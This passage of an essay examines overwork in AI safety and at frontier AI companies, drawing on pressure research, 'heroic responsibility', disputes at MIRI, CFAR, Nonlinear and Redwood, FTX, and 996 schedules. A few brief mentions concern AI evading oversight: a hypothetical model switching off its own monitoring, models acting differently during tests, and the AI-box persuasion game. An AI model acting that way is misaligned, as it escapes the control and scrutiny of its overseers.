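### Hurry, high stakes and threat

In the best-known experiment on hurry, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, and the students passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the path. According to Stanford SPARQ, a research center, 63% of those with time to spare stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. Whether a student was about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference, but 40 people are too few to rule out an effect.

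Darley and Batson thought some of the hurried students had noticed the man but were torn between helping him and not keeping the experimenter waiting. A safety tester who sees a strange result an hour before a report is due might similarly not investigate it. But the students were in a hurry for only minutes, while a researcher who expects AGI in three years can usually spend an hour on a strange result, unless their organization has filled those years with one urgent deadline after another.

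High stakes can also make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested memory, movement and problem-solving. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, and 400 was nearly what an average person there spent in a month. People reached the highest level of performance in 26% of games at the lowest stakes, 22% at the middle stakes and 6% at the highest. In a puzzle about fitting pieces into a frame, nobody playing for the largest prize reached that level.

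The economists then tested 24 MIT students, who could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for four minutes' work. With more money at stake, they did better at pressing two keys alternately but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to ten. If this carries over to AI safety work, a sense of enormous stakes could help someone label a thousand model outputs but make them worse at finding a flaw in an argument.

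The finding that large rewards can hurt performance may not carry over well to AI safety research. The players had a few minutes to win an unusually large amount of money, while a safety researcher has months to notice and fix mistakes, and the feeling that humanity's fate is at stake varies from day to day. The result is more relevant to a single tense decision, such as whether to halt a model's release tonight. The experiments were also small, and the drop in performance was clear in only about half of the games played in India.

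Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that whole organizations become rigid under threat. Their "threat-rigidity" thesis holds that people take in less information, leave decisions to fewer leaders and fall back on what they know best. This can work well against a familiar danger, as when a fire crew follows its training, but it works badly when the danger is new, because the old response may not fit.

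The thesis gives safety organizations a reason to worry because AI is a new danger. A frightened lab might keep running the evaluations it knows how to run after models have learned to behave differently during tests. The thesis is more relevant than a four-minute game because it deals with organizations over long periods, but it came from combining earlier research, without testing it on research groups. Other research suggests that people facing a loss often gamble to avoid it, so a threatened organization could also become reckless.

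The evidence closest to everyday research comes from *Creativity Under the Gun*, a 2002 article by Teresa Amabile and colleagues, who collected more than 9,000 diary entries from 177 people working on creative projects at seven American companies. On the days with the most time pressure, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days, and the effect lasted into the following days. They generally believed they had been more creative under pressure, so a researcher who claims to think best before a deadline could be mistaken.

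Some people did remain creative under great pressure when they could concentrate on one problem and believed the urgency was real, which Amabile's team called feeling "on a mission". Many people in AI safety would recognize the feeling. More often, time pressure came with meetings, interruptions and sudden changes of plan, which left people feeling as if they were on a treadmill. Those conditions may have caused some of the loss of creativity, and the diaries can't separate their effects from those of the pressure itself. A safety team that wants a productive sprint should therefore cancel most of its meetings before adding hours.

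### When there is too little urgency

Deadlines can help people start. In a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, people paid to proofread three texts found more errors when they had a deadline for each text than when all three were due at the end. But when Nicholas Burger and colleagues (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours in five weeks, weekly minimums didn't help them finish. Deadlines may be most useful for people who would otherwise put everything off. They are also easier to set for proofreading than for coming up with a good idea.

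Calm can distort judgment as well. Rob Bensinger, replying to Salamon, complained about writing that treats life before and after AGI as separate worlds. Parents who want their children to grow up safely have an ordinary reason to care about AI. He was also wary of posts that associate worrying less about extinction with words such as "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the connection. Readers of such posts may come to feel that short timelines are unhealthy without asking whether they are true.

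People have a motive to believe that AGI is far away if they want a quiet life, or that it is close if they enjoy feeling important. Recent forecasts suggest that people have more often erred by thinking it is too far away, since nearly everyone Benjamin Todd checked had expected too little progress. Someone who spends five years on a careful research program may find that the systems it was meant for are obsolete. Checking the forecasts every few months might have prevented that, though working fewer hours would not have.

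Schmied's and Bensinger's worries both suggest making some decisions before the work begins. A team can set a deadline for a particular result, write down what would make it abandon the project, and ask someone outside the team to judge whether that has happened. The deadline still encourages people to work hard, but the decision to stop doesn't depend on people who have just given up their weekends for the project.

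## Heroic responsibility as a cause of overwork

A researcher can choose a sensible time to stop work and still feel they have no right to go home. Rationalists often connect this feeling with "heroic responsibility", an idea from a Harry Potter fan novel.

### Harry's rule

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, introduced many readers to the rationalist community. In one scene, Hermione thinks the responsible way to deal with a bullying problem is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry disagrees and describes what he calls heroic responsibility, under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault" and trying your best is no excuse. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines the idea as a responsibility to get the job done without shifting any of that responsibility onto others.

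Heroic responsibility goes beyond doing an assigned job well. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a model can switch off its own monitoring. Doing the job well means writing a clear report and making sure the right manager reads it. A tester who takes heroic responsibility also cares whether anyone fixes the flaw. If the manager does nothing, the tester goes to someone else, offers to write the fix, or argues for delaying the release. This needn't take long, since one awkward phone call might achieve more than working every weekend for a month.

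Yudkowsky had written about effort in similar terms before the novel, warning in essays from 2008 that people who set out to "try" often stop once they have done enough to say they tried. One of them, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, describes a game in which he played an AI and had to persuade someone, through text alone, to let it out of a box. He won at first, then played three more games for higher stakes, lost two and quit. He wrote that the desperate effort had wrecked him for that day and the next, and that he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. People in AI safety may have to keep going for years rather than the hours those games lasted.

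By April 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity was very unlikely to survive AI. In a post usually known as "Death with Dignity", he suggested that people aim to improve the odds, however slightly, and find dignity in doing so. He measured dignity in log odds, so each doubling of the odds of survival counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half.

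Someone can do well by this standard even if everyone dies, which Harry's rule doesn't allow. But there is always more dignity to earn, so the standard can still give someone a reason to keep working at midnight if they are looking for one.

### From responsibility to a 70-hour week

Heroic responsibility could lead to overwork through an argument like this:

1. Few other people are working on the problem, so each person's contribution matters a great deal.

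2. Everyone's future is at stake, so personal costs are tiny by comparison.

3. Handing a task to someone else doesn't end a person's responsibility for the outcome.

4. Therefore, no one is ever justified in stopping.

How many people work on the problem depends on what counts as the problem. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) argue in *PSA* that almost nobody works on alignment itself. Much of the AI safety community does less direct work, such as evaluating models, assessing risks or shaping policy. Nguyen and peterbarnett don't work on alignment either, and they don't say that everyone else is making a mistake.

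Many people want to work on AI safety, though. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

A shortage of researchers can be a reason to train more of them rather than work longer hours. Suppose a senior researcher works 20 extra hours a week at half their normal rate, which adds the equivalent of 10 normal hours of research. If they instead spend five of their ordinary hours guiding a newcomer, who then produces the equivalent of 20 hours of the senior researcher's work, the field gains 15 hours and the senior researcher works no extra hours. This assumes that the newcomer is good and wouldn't have found another mentor.

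High stakes alone don't favor long hours. Suppose a rested researcher would lower the chance of a catastrophe by three in a million, and an exhausted one would lower it by two in a million. The rested researcher does more good whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or eight billion. The stakes matter more when another hour of work would help a little, because even a minuscule reduction in the risk to eight billion people can then seem to outweigh an evening with friends.

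The argument fails because being responsible for an outcome does not require doing all the work oneself. Someone who wants a flaw fixed by morning should give the job to whoever is most likely to fix it by then. If they have been working for 14 hours, that may well be a colleague who has just slept. Heroic responsibility requires them to check that the colleague succeeded, but checking may take only ten minutes.

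Someone who is responsible for success should also sleep if sleeping makes success more likely. A researcher who approves a flawed experiment at midnight can't defend the decision by pointing out how hard they were working, because under Harry's rule, trying your best is not an excuse.

Even heroic responsibility allows people to stop working once another hour would no longer improve the outcome, counting its effect on later work, but that point could come late. If a safety researcher's useful output peaked at about 63 hours a week, as the munition workers' did, heroic responsibility would seem to require a 63-hour week. Anyone who wants to work less needs another reason, and the obvious one is that they care about other things too.

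### What defenders of the idea get right

A recent defense comes from *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk by the forum member kuhanj to organizers of university effective altruism groups. Kuhanj thinks the movement became too timid after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had committed fraud and had been one of the movement's largest donors. Kuhanj wants more urgency and ambition, but within firm limits, including a commitment to nonviolence.

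Kuhanj's examples of moral courage include Oskar Schindler, who spent his fortune saving more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust. In the discussion afterward, a reader brought up Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Kuhanj added Vasily Arkhipov, another Soviet officer, who opposed the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. All three men could have told themselves that their job was to follow orders.

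AI safety owes a lot to people who went beyond their assigned roles. When Yudkowsky and a few others took up the problem in the 2000s, it was hardly anyone's job.

These are good reasons to admire people who act when their role doesn't require it, but they have little to do with long hours. Petrov needed a clear head for a few minutes, so his example supports getting enough sleep more than it supports working overtime.

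One commenter often adopts the heroic mindset but doesn't want to encourage it, because its track record seems quite bad. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The commenter also thought the mindset leads people to cut important corners and undervalue management and maintenance. They may take a gamble because "even a 1% chance" would justify it, when the real chance is 0.0001%.

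Kuhanj replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility than too much. That harm is easy to miss because it comes from inaction, such as wealthy people failing to reduce poverty. Kuhanj had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything.

Kuhanj and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter agreed that the world would be better if more people thought like effective altruists, but was giving advice to people who already do. Kuhanj accepted that people who already put their impact first can overdo it. Heroic responsibility may be good advice for a billionaire who gives nothing away but not for an alignment researcher who has worked for months without a day off.

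Kuhanj also rejects the idea that everything is one's own fault and prefers to look for the most helpful thing to do, whether or not it is "my responsibility". On this view, the tester could still pursue the ignored flaw without feeling guilty about every other flaw in the company's models.

### Saviors and visible sacrifice

Heroic responsibility may appeal to people partly because a life-or-death mission is exciting. Kuhanj quotes Larissa MacFarquhar, who wrote in *Strangers Drowning* that some people feel most alive in wartime, when duty becomes more exciting than ordinary freedom. For the extreme altruists she profiled, "it is always wartime". Unlike soldiers, people who feel responsible for every stranger in need can't expect their duty to end.

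In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, Holly Elmore calls it delusional to work on AI risk in the belief that there must be some way to fix it single-handedly. She thinks many people will each have to do a small part. They might not all do it, and everyone could die, but she doesn't think that would be the campaigners' fault.

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a 2022 LessWrong post, attributes much of the burnout in the community to its constant hints that people aren't good enough and can't become so. The author, who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment and had recently cried over humanity's future, had no objection to ambition and wanted people to make bigger bets.

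A commenter on the post thought the two pressures worked together. In the commenter's view, people believe the world will burn unless someone acts, so a day off with their family feels like a betrayal. They also believe they aren't good enough to prevent it, so they sacrifice everything else they value, hoping to become good enough. Someone else in the discussion quoted one of Yudkowsky's own short stories, in which a character warns that thinking "I am responsible for the whole world" is self-indulgent even if it's true.

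A comment on *My model of EA burnout*, another LessWrong post, explains the problem as a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more power over it they need to keep their efforts from feeling pointless. By this account, someone who feels responsible for the whole future of AI but controls one small experiment is likely to feel that their efforts are pointless. Working 70 hours a week instead of 40 gives them more time with the experiment but hardly any more power over the future.

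Praise for sacrifice could make this worse. Kuhanj wants effective altruism groups to celebrate ethical commitment and hold up examples of moral courage. This could encourage people to do useful things that are unpopular or frightening, but people can spot an exhausted colleague more easily than they can tell whether that colleague's research reduced the risk from AI. If a group admires people who skip vacations, its members will soon make sure others know they skipped theirs. Like some of the consultants Reid studied, they may win praise just by seeming to work all the time.

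None of this earns credit under Harry's rule. Someone who stays late to look committed is doing what Harry accused Hermione of, playing the part of a responsible person.

Critch compares overwork to addiction, which takes no willpower to indulge but comes at the expense of a person's other needs. His explanation doesn't rely on guilt or status. He points out that a workaholic isn't a masochist, because part of the person enjoys the work and can do a great deal of it, while other parts need a break. He says the mind "needs" something, such as friendship, if going without it eventually causes that need to take over everything else.

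If Critch is right, telling people they aren't responsible for saving the world won't help everyone who overworks, because some would still stay at the office out of interest in the problem.

One reader thought effective altruists already heard too much about self-care. Only about 23% of those who disclosed their donations in a 2014 survey had given at least 10% of their income, so many could presumably push themselves harder. Another reader replied that giving away more money needn't mean losing sleep or time with friends, while working longer hours often does.

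### Soares's alternative to guilt

In the mid-2010s Nate Soares, who led the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote a series of essays called *Replacing Guilt*. He agrees with Harry that results matter more than effort, so he sees no virtue in working yourself ragged.

Soares wants people to act because they want the world to be better, not because they "should". He also advises them to decide how good a result needs to be, then reach that standard with as little effort as possible. For example, if a policymaker needs two accurate pages by Friday, a researcher gains nothing by staying up late to write ten.

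There will always be more work to do, though many people imagine they will rest once everything is done. Soares suggests that they instead find a pace they can comfortably keep up. A safety researcher can then go home with many problems unsolved, as they would have to on any other day.

This approach removes guilt but doesn't necessarily shorten the week. Someone who wants to prevent extinction more than anything else could still work 80 hours with a clear conscience. But under this approach, other wants count too. A researcher who would get slightly more done in a 63-hour week can choose to work 45 hours because they also want to see their children, without having to prove that seeing them improves the research.

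Kuhanj also wants people to be motivated by something better than guilt or fear, and recommends meditation to cultivate generosity and compassion. A commenter who had meditated for years said it hadn't transformed them and doubted that everyone in the movement should spend much time on it.

### Does the idea cause long hours?

Nobody seems to have measured whether heroic responsibility causes overwork. A forum member called Halle cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. The figures don't include a comparison with other industries, which another member asked about. They also don't show how many hours people worked or whether they believed in heroic responsibility.

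Kuhanj says that *Strangers Drowning* prompted a decision to take ethics much more seriously, and that long hours and weekend work now look like "a walk in the park" beside the sacrifices of history's most committed protesters. This suggests that ideas like heroic responsibility can at least make long hours easier to accept. But a commenter on the talk suspected that heroic responsibility depends mostly on genes or early childhood. The commenter was strongly motivated by justice at age ten, more so than their siblings.

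The idea could also attract people who already work too much. A student who has always studied until two in the morning may love Harry's speech because it makes the habit sound noble. Many people, including consultants and startup founders, work 70 hours a week without trying to save the world, so long hours at a safety organization may be due more to ambition or a demanding manager than to a belief in heroic responsibility.

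A fairly cheap experiment could separate some of these explanations. Organizers could include a talk on heroic responsibility at half of their retreats, chosen at random, and ask all attendees to log their working hours for a few weeks before the retreat and again six months later. If hours rose more among people who heard the talk, the idea would be at least partly responsible. Organizers could also use the first set of logs to check whether people who liked the talk were already working longer hours.

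## Disputes over working conditions at safety and effective altruist organizations

Some people overwork because of their employer, whatever they believe about heroic responsibility. Outsiders mostly hear about working conditions at safety and effective altruist organizations when former staff complain in public and the organization responds. These complaints are mainly about pressure, boundaries and pay, and they rarely include the number of hours worked.

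### MIRI and CFAR

From 2015 to 2017, Jessica Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. She also spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), then led by Anna Salamon. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she alleged that life at both became more intense around 2017, when their leaders came to expect AGI sooner.

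By her account, MIRI became so secretive that researchers weren't supposed to ask each other what they were working on. People worked hard to persuade her that AGI was near, and discouraged her from publishing her own forecast in case the discussion made AI arrive sooner. She came to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job.

Taylor didn't allege long hours at MIRI. She had no trouble with an overbooked calendar, and only vaguely recalled that CFAR's staff were overworked around workshops. But she and many others spent most of their social lives in the same community, often working on their own and each other's psychological problems. People who spend their evenings discussing the end of the world with colleagues may get very little rest, even on a 40-hour week.

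Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he thought she had misconstrued some conversations. His main example concerned a plan for using advanced AI safely, not working conditions.

Much of the discussion concerned the cause of Taylor's mental health crisis in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a circle of people around a former head of MIRI, though he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that many readers seemed to think his comment had discredited her. Nobody can establish the cause of one person's illness from a comment thread, so her account is weak evidence that short timelines damage people's health.

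A pseudonymous commenter alleged more directly that CFAR employees and volunteers adopted Salamon's short timelines almost overnight, and that she put substantial pressure on her team to act accordingly. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, hadn't experienced this but couldn't rule it out. Someone who worked there from 2016 to 2020 said the description didn't match their experience at all and that several of the claims seemed flatly false.

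Sabien found the complaints about boundaries more believable. In his view, CFAR blurred the line between workshops, the parties afterward and events for alumni. Staff also had to join in "circling", a group practice that often leaves people emotionally exposed. He skipped the sessions for several months after new colleagues joined, until someone told him that attending was part of the job. He said he had a fairly secure position and is relatively socially oblivious, so he could imagine a junior employee being more anxious than he was.

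### Nonlinear

In September 2023, Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, a report on a small organization that started AI safety projects. Its three core staff moved between rented houses around the world, and their in-person employees lived with them. Two former employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, had worked there for about five months in 2022. Pace spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and concluded that both had "quite horrendous experiences", but warned readers that he had mostly looked for negative information.

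That December, Nonlinear replied with contracts, messages and an appendix of about 200 pages. It called the allegations false, misleading or exaggerated and attributed the two women's distress to long-standing mental health problems.

| Subject | The former employees' account | Nonlinear's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month, with unclear rules about which expenses the organization would cover | A package worth about $70,000 a year, including housing, food and travel |
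| Isolation | The founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including their families | Alice spent one of her four months with her family, and Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two months |
| Housework | They did all the chores because their time was supposedly worth less | Chloe had accepted an assistant's job, and these tasks took about 10% of her time |
| Days off | Chloe had to organize a trip on hers | This took one hour and never happened again |

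The last row shows the clearest disagreement about hours. Chloe wrote that she badly needed a day to herself when one of the founders asked her to arrange a group outing to another Caribbean island. She had just woken up and hadn't eaten. She had less than an hour to check travel requirements for seven people, book a ferry and get everyone to it. On the island, she called about ten rental companies looking for an all-terrain vehicle while the others sat in a café.

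Chloe and Nonlinear agree that she had to work on a day off and that she complained. Nonlinear describes the work as an hour's work in exchange for a free trip. Chloe recalls that her manager accepted the complaint and that they then struggled to find a solution, while Nonlinear considers the matter closed.

Even on Chloe's account, this spoiled only one day, and she normally had two days off a week. Her reason for not refusing matters more. She didn't have the energy to negotiate, because she already had to negotiate for things like a ride to a medical errand 30 minutes away. An employee in that position may agree to work on a Saturday so that she can refuse something more important later.

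The pay arrangement also made it harder to leave. Only $12,000 of the $70,000 was cash, and the rest was worth nothing to someone who quit. One reader thought the written contract was clear but pointed out that the job advertisement had offered $60,000 to $100,000 a year without mentioning that much of it would be travel. Others disputed whether the benefits were worth as much as Nonlinear said. Pace reports that Alice had €700 in the bank when she quit, while Nonlinear says she had told them about a separate business that earned about $3,000 a month.

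Nonlinear emphasizes that only two of its 21 employees complained, and that unhappy former staff are common everywhere. If one employee in ten ends up this unhappy, an organization with 21 employees has about a 64% chance of having at least two. But Pace counted only two employees who worked with the founders in person, and both were unhappy. At the same one-in-ten rate, the chance that both would be unhappy is 1%. This calculation exaggerates the case against Nonlinear, because Alice and Chloe knew each other and may have influenced each other, and Pace investigated because he had heard complaints. Still, the satisfaction of remote staff can't show what it was like to live in the house.

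Nonlinear now has only remote employees and no longer uses that pay arrangement, though it admits almost none of the allegations.

### Redwood Research

In March 2023 an anonymous group published a critique of Redwood Research, the lab where Buck Shlegeris works. Most of it was about research and funding, but it also alleged an intense work culture and a high rate of burnout. The critics wrote that some of Redwood's leaders didn't consider rapid turnover and burnout significant problems. Shlegeris had tentatively expressed a similar view in public the year before, arguing that a high level of burnout might be optimal, although he was discussing whether people should take that risk themselves.

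The critics said they had heard of several people Redwood fired, sometimes with little warning, after a personal problem or conflict at work made them temporarily less productive. They also described trial periods of up to four months, during which some candidates felt stressed by the constant evaluation. They knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity, which is a lot for a lab that had between 6 and 15 research staff.

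They complained that Redwood was making short-sighted decisions that didn't even increase its output. They didn't object to long hours in general or say how many hours anyone worked. They also acknowledged that some of the burnout might be due to the kind of people Redwood hired, many of whom expected AGI soon.

Redwood told the critics privately that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture. Nate Thomas, then a leader of the lab, replied publicly that its biggest mistake was growing too quickly, which put stress on inexperienced managers. Two people from its main funder had warned him about this several times. He felt bad that some staff had an unexpectedly bad experience, and expected a smaller team to get better management. His reply didn't address the alleged firings. Redwood Research's staff profile *Nate Thomas* lists him as chair of its board and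 chief executive of Constellation, an AI safety research center.

In the discussion, a former employee said the job had been awful, mainly for the reasons the critics gave. Another person said they had learned from an automated email that their short contract was ending early, and got no response when they wrote to several staff. After talking to Shlegeris, they attributed this to a communication problem and remained optimistic about Redwood.

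Another commenter, who had spoken to current and former staff, thought it far from obvious that working ten fewer hours a week would make Redwood more productive in the long run. They suggested hiring a therapist or productivity coach for the office and explaining the expected hours better before people started. These changes would help with the complaints about surprise and pressure, and Redwood could make them without first deciding how many hours are best.

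### The emergency as a reason to leave things as they are

When readers of Salamon's essay on emergencies discussed burnout, one blamed it more on poor working conditions than on personal choice. Salamon replied, without naming anyone, that she had sometimes heard people use the AI emergency to justify not improving poor conditions for others, because doing so would take up managers' time.

Pace reports similar language at Nonlinear. He says one of the founders emailed Alice that a matter was urgent because their own problems mustn't slow down people trying to save the world. Nonlinear says it hired Chloe to handle household tasks so that two of the founders could spend more time on AI safety.

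Hiring an assistant for that reason is sensible if the assistant knows what the job involves. Problems start when managers answer every complaint by pointing to the importance of the work. A manager who believes that the next year will decide humanity's future can always find something more urgent than an unclear contract or an employee having to work on a Saturday.

The argument often fails even if saving time is all that matters. Suppose a manager needs 40 hours to write clear rules about days off, trial periods and dismissal, and that the organization loses three months of someone's work, or about 520 hours, each time a person resigns. The rules are worth writing if they have more than an 8% chance of preventing one resignation. If a manager's hour is worth three of anyone else's, the chance need only be above 23%. A team with a deadline next week could reasonably write the rules afterward,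 but an organization that expects to exist for another year has little excuse for putting them off.

Salamon also suspected that some people who want urgent work done encourage newcomers to expect community and support that don't exist. This could get a few months of hard work out of someone who has moved across the world for the job, but it also gives them a good reason to leave and to warn their friends.

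### Alameda Research and FTX

Before November 2022, people arguing for hard work in effective altruism could cite Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX. One Effective Altruism Forum member did, saying that he apparently never drank or took holidays because he believed they made him less productive.

Caroline Ellison, then co-chief executive of Alameda, told a journalist that Bankman-Fried could work harder than most people because he really wanted to give his wealth away. She thought anyone who cared that much could sustain that effort and "do a lot more than a lot of people realize". Bankman-Fried said people should push themselves, but not to the point of burning out, and that finding the line was a constant struggle.

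In the same article, an early employee named Croghan said that fewer than half of the ten people they had started with were still there. Croghan thought many of them had known what they were doing was "not sustainable". Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder of Alameda, has said that she and a group of colleagues quit in 2018 partly over risk management and business ethics.

FTX collapsed because Alameda had used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Exhaustion is a poor explanation for deceiving customers and lenders over a long period, though it might help explain a missed accounting error. Many banks and startups demand similar hours without committing fraud. Fraud and overwork could also have a common cause, such as the belief that an important enough goal excuses people from ordinary limits.

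Lost sleep may have worsened some decisions at FTX, but nobody can know what the same people would have done if rested. The collapse removes a favorite example of extreme hours leading to success. Someone who reread the old forum discussion two years later remarked that the comment about Bankman-Fried now read "pretty differently". The member who started that discussion by defending very hard work had already changed their mind, and thought an ordinary working day was probably best for most people in the long run.

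### When it is hard to say no

An employee whose director expects 70-hour weeks has to consider what will happen if they stop, unlike a researcher who chooses those hours and can cut back at any time. At most companies, the worst outcome is losing the job. Where colleagues are also housemates and close friends, an employee may fear losing their home and much of their social life too. In a small field, they may also need a good reference from the same director to work anywhere else.

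Pace generally believes adults should be free to accept jobs that turn out to hurt them. He made an exception here because he thought the founders had intimidated Alice and Chloe into accepting some of what happened, which Nonlinear denies. But people can feel unable to refuse even when nobody has threatened them. A candidate three months into a trial at a lab they admire will probably come in on Saturday if everyone else does, whether or not the lab wants them to.

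Asking what happened to the last person who refused long hours is therefore more informative than asking whether the hours are voluntary. At CFAR, Sabien could skip circling for months, but not indefinitely. An organization that says weekend work is optional should be able to point to someone who never does it and has still been promoted.

Living and working with friends has advantages too. Taylor met many of her current friends through MIRI and the surrounding community, enjoyed much of the research, and didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google. Housemates who share an unusual worry may also find it easier to talk about. An employer can keep most of these benefits by paying a full salary in cash and letting employees rent their own rooms, so that nobody has to resign to move out.

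Pace recommends that anyone who works for Nonlinear's founders get a legal employment contract, a salary paid into their bank account and written records of all financial agreements. That is good advice for any small organization, even one with well-liked founders. A commenter on his report similarly thought that the community tolerates poor boundaries and then blames individuals when an experiment goes wrong, though it should have noticed beforehand that the arrangement was badly designed.

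### How common are long hours?

These cases can't show what a typical safety nonprofit is like. Staff who work reasonable hours rarely write about it, and organizations that face no complaints have no reason to publish a defense. People who fear retaliation also stay silent, so the public record could be missing bad workplaces as well as good ones.

Dan H, who defended 80-hour weeks in the discussion of Redwood, said that some research labs set themselves apart by keeping ordinary hours, but he didn't name any or say how their results compared. In the 2025 debate over chilling out, the people who described 50- and 70-hour weeks were reporting their own habits, so their accounts don't show what their employers required.

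No one seems to regularly survey hours across safety organizations, and the people who answer a forum question about their schedules are unlikely to be typical. Stated policies would be useful but not enough, because employees with 40-hour contracts may still be answering messages at midnight.

Funders are well placed to collect better figures, since they already ask organizations for budgets and results. They could pay someone independent to ask staff how many hours they worked last week, how many they believe their manager expects, and whether they could refuse extra work without harming their careers. Many safety organizations are so small that a published average could reveal individual answers, so the results would have to combine several organizations. Funders could also ask each organization how many people left in the past year, which requires no survey.

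## Long hours at frontier AI companies

Many safety researchers work at AI companies, where their hours depend partly on when a competitor plans to launch its next model. Journalists have reported more on hours at these companies than anyone has on hours at safety nonprofits, though most of the evidence comes from interviews.

### 996 and Chinese law

The 996 schedule of 72 hours a week comes from Chinese technology companies that were trying to grow quickly in the 2010s. In 2019, Chinese programmers protested by publishing a list of companies that used it. They named the project 996.ICU because they thought the schedule risked putting people in intensive care. Jack Ma, who founded the online retailer Alibaba, called the schedule a blessing.

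In August 2021, China's Supreme People's Court and labor ministry published ten model cases about overtime. In one of them, a courier company had fired a worker who refused to work 996. People often say that the court ruled 996 illegal, but a labor arbitration commission had decided that case, as the South China Morning Post reported. The commission found that the schedule broke the law and ordered the company to pay the worker 8,000 yuan, about $1,200.

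Local courts and arbitrators must consult model cases but aren't bound by them, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021). The 996 schedule was already illegal. China Briefing's *"996" is Ruled Illegal* gives the limits as eight hours a day and 40 a week, plus up to 36 hours of overtime a month. Even with two hours of breaks a day, someone working 996 would use up the month's overtime before the end of the second week.

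Some companies cut hours in 2021, after the deaths of two young employees at the online retailer Pinduoduo caused public anger. When ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reduced overtime, some employees were unhappy because their pay fell by 10% to 20%. Many other companies carried on as before, and China Justice Observer's *China Releases Typical Cases of Overtime Labor Disputes* (2022) describes 996 as still common.

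### The schedule reaches American startups

By the summer of 2025, AI startups in the US were openly advertising similar hours. Fortune (2025) quotes a job listing from Rilla, a New York startup, that told people not to apply unless they were excited about working about 70 hours a week in person. Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, required 80 hours a week from new employees, according to Entrepreneur's *What Is 996?*. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reports that another startup, Sonatic, advertised a job that required people to be on site seven days a week and came with free housing and a subscription to a dating service.

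Employers have since become even more candid, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* (2026). Stan's *Rilla pays $1.7M a year in rent for 72-hour-week staff* (2026) reports that Rilla now spends that amount on housing stipends so that these staff can live near the office. This could protect their sleep, since an hour's commute each way takes 12 hours of a six-day week. The stipends also make quitting more expensive, though less so than if Rilla owned the apartments.

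Job ads show what employers want, but not how many people work such hours. The best evidence on that comes from meal purchases on corporate cards. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) compares when employees of San Francisco businesses bought meals on Ramp cards in January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. A noticeably larger share of purchases fell between noon and midnight on Saturdays in 2025. The increase in New York was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than an extra working day.

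This is good evidence that more people in San Francisco were working on Saturdays, but it doesn't show whether they worked four hours or twelve. The figures would also rise if a company started paying for meals for staff who had always worked weekends. The increase wasn't limited to technology companies, so AI startups can't be the whole explanation.

Payroll records might not help much in measuring hours at frontier AI companies. Most of the engineers there earn a salary, and California exempts employers from paying many of them overtime, so companies have little reason to count their hours.

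Other counts are weaker evidence. Fast AI Jobs' *The 996 Question* used a language model to find 1,338 AI startup job ads that mention long hours, weekend work or an unusually intense pace. Some of these ads may mention only the pace, so fewer than 1,338 may ask for extra hours. A survey by Clutch, a directory of business services, found that only 2% of employees work more than 60 hours a week, which is compatible with much longer hours at a small number of AI companies.

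Axios links the return of long hours to a weak job market, in which employers no longer have to offer work-life balance to attract people. This may explain why someone accepts a seven-day job at an unknown startup, but it does not explain the hours of top AI researchers well, since they could easily find work elsewhere.

### Hours at the largest AI companies

Top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, according to the Wall Street Journal report *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025). A 100-hour week leaves someone who sleeps eight hours a night with 12 hours for everything else. Several of the researchers compared their situation to war.

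The report was about a core group, but other outlets soon applied it to everyone at the companies. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* said that a job at America's AI giants now means working 80 to 100 hours a week. A typical engineer at these companies may work far less.

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) recounts what they said:

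| Company | What workers described |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One former technical employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and described weekend work and regular "crisis meetings" |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Major pushes can last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week |
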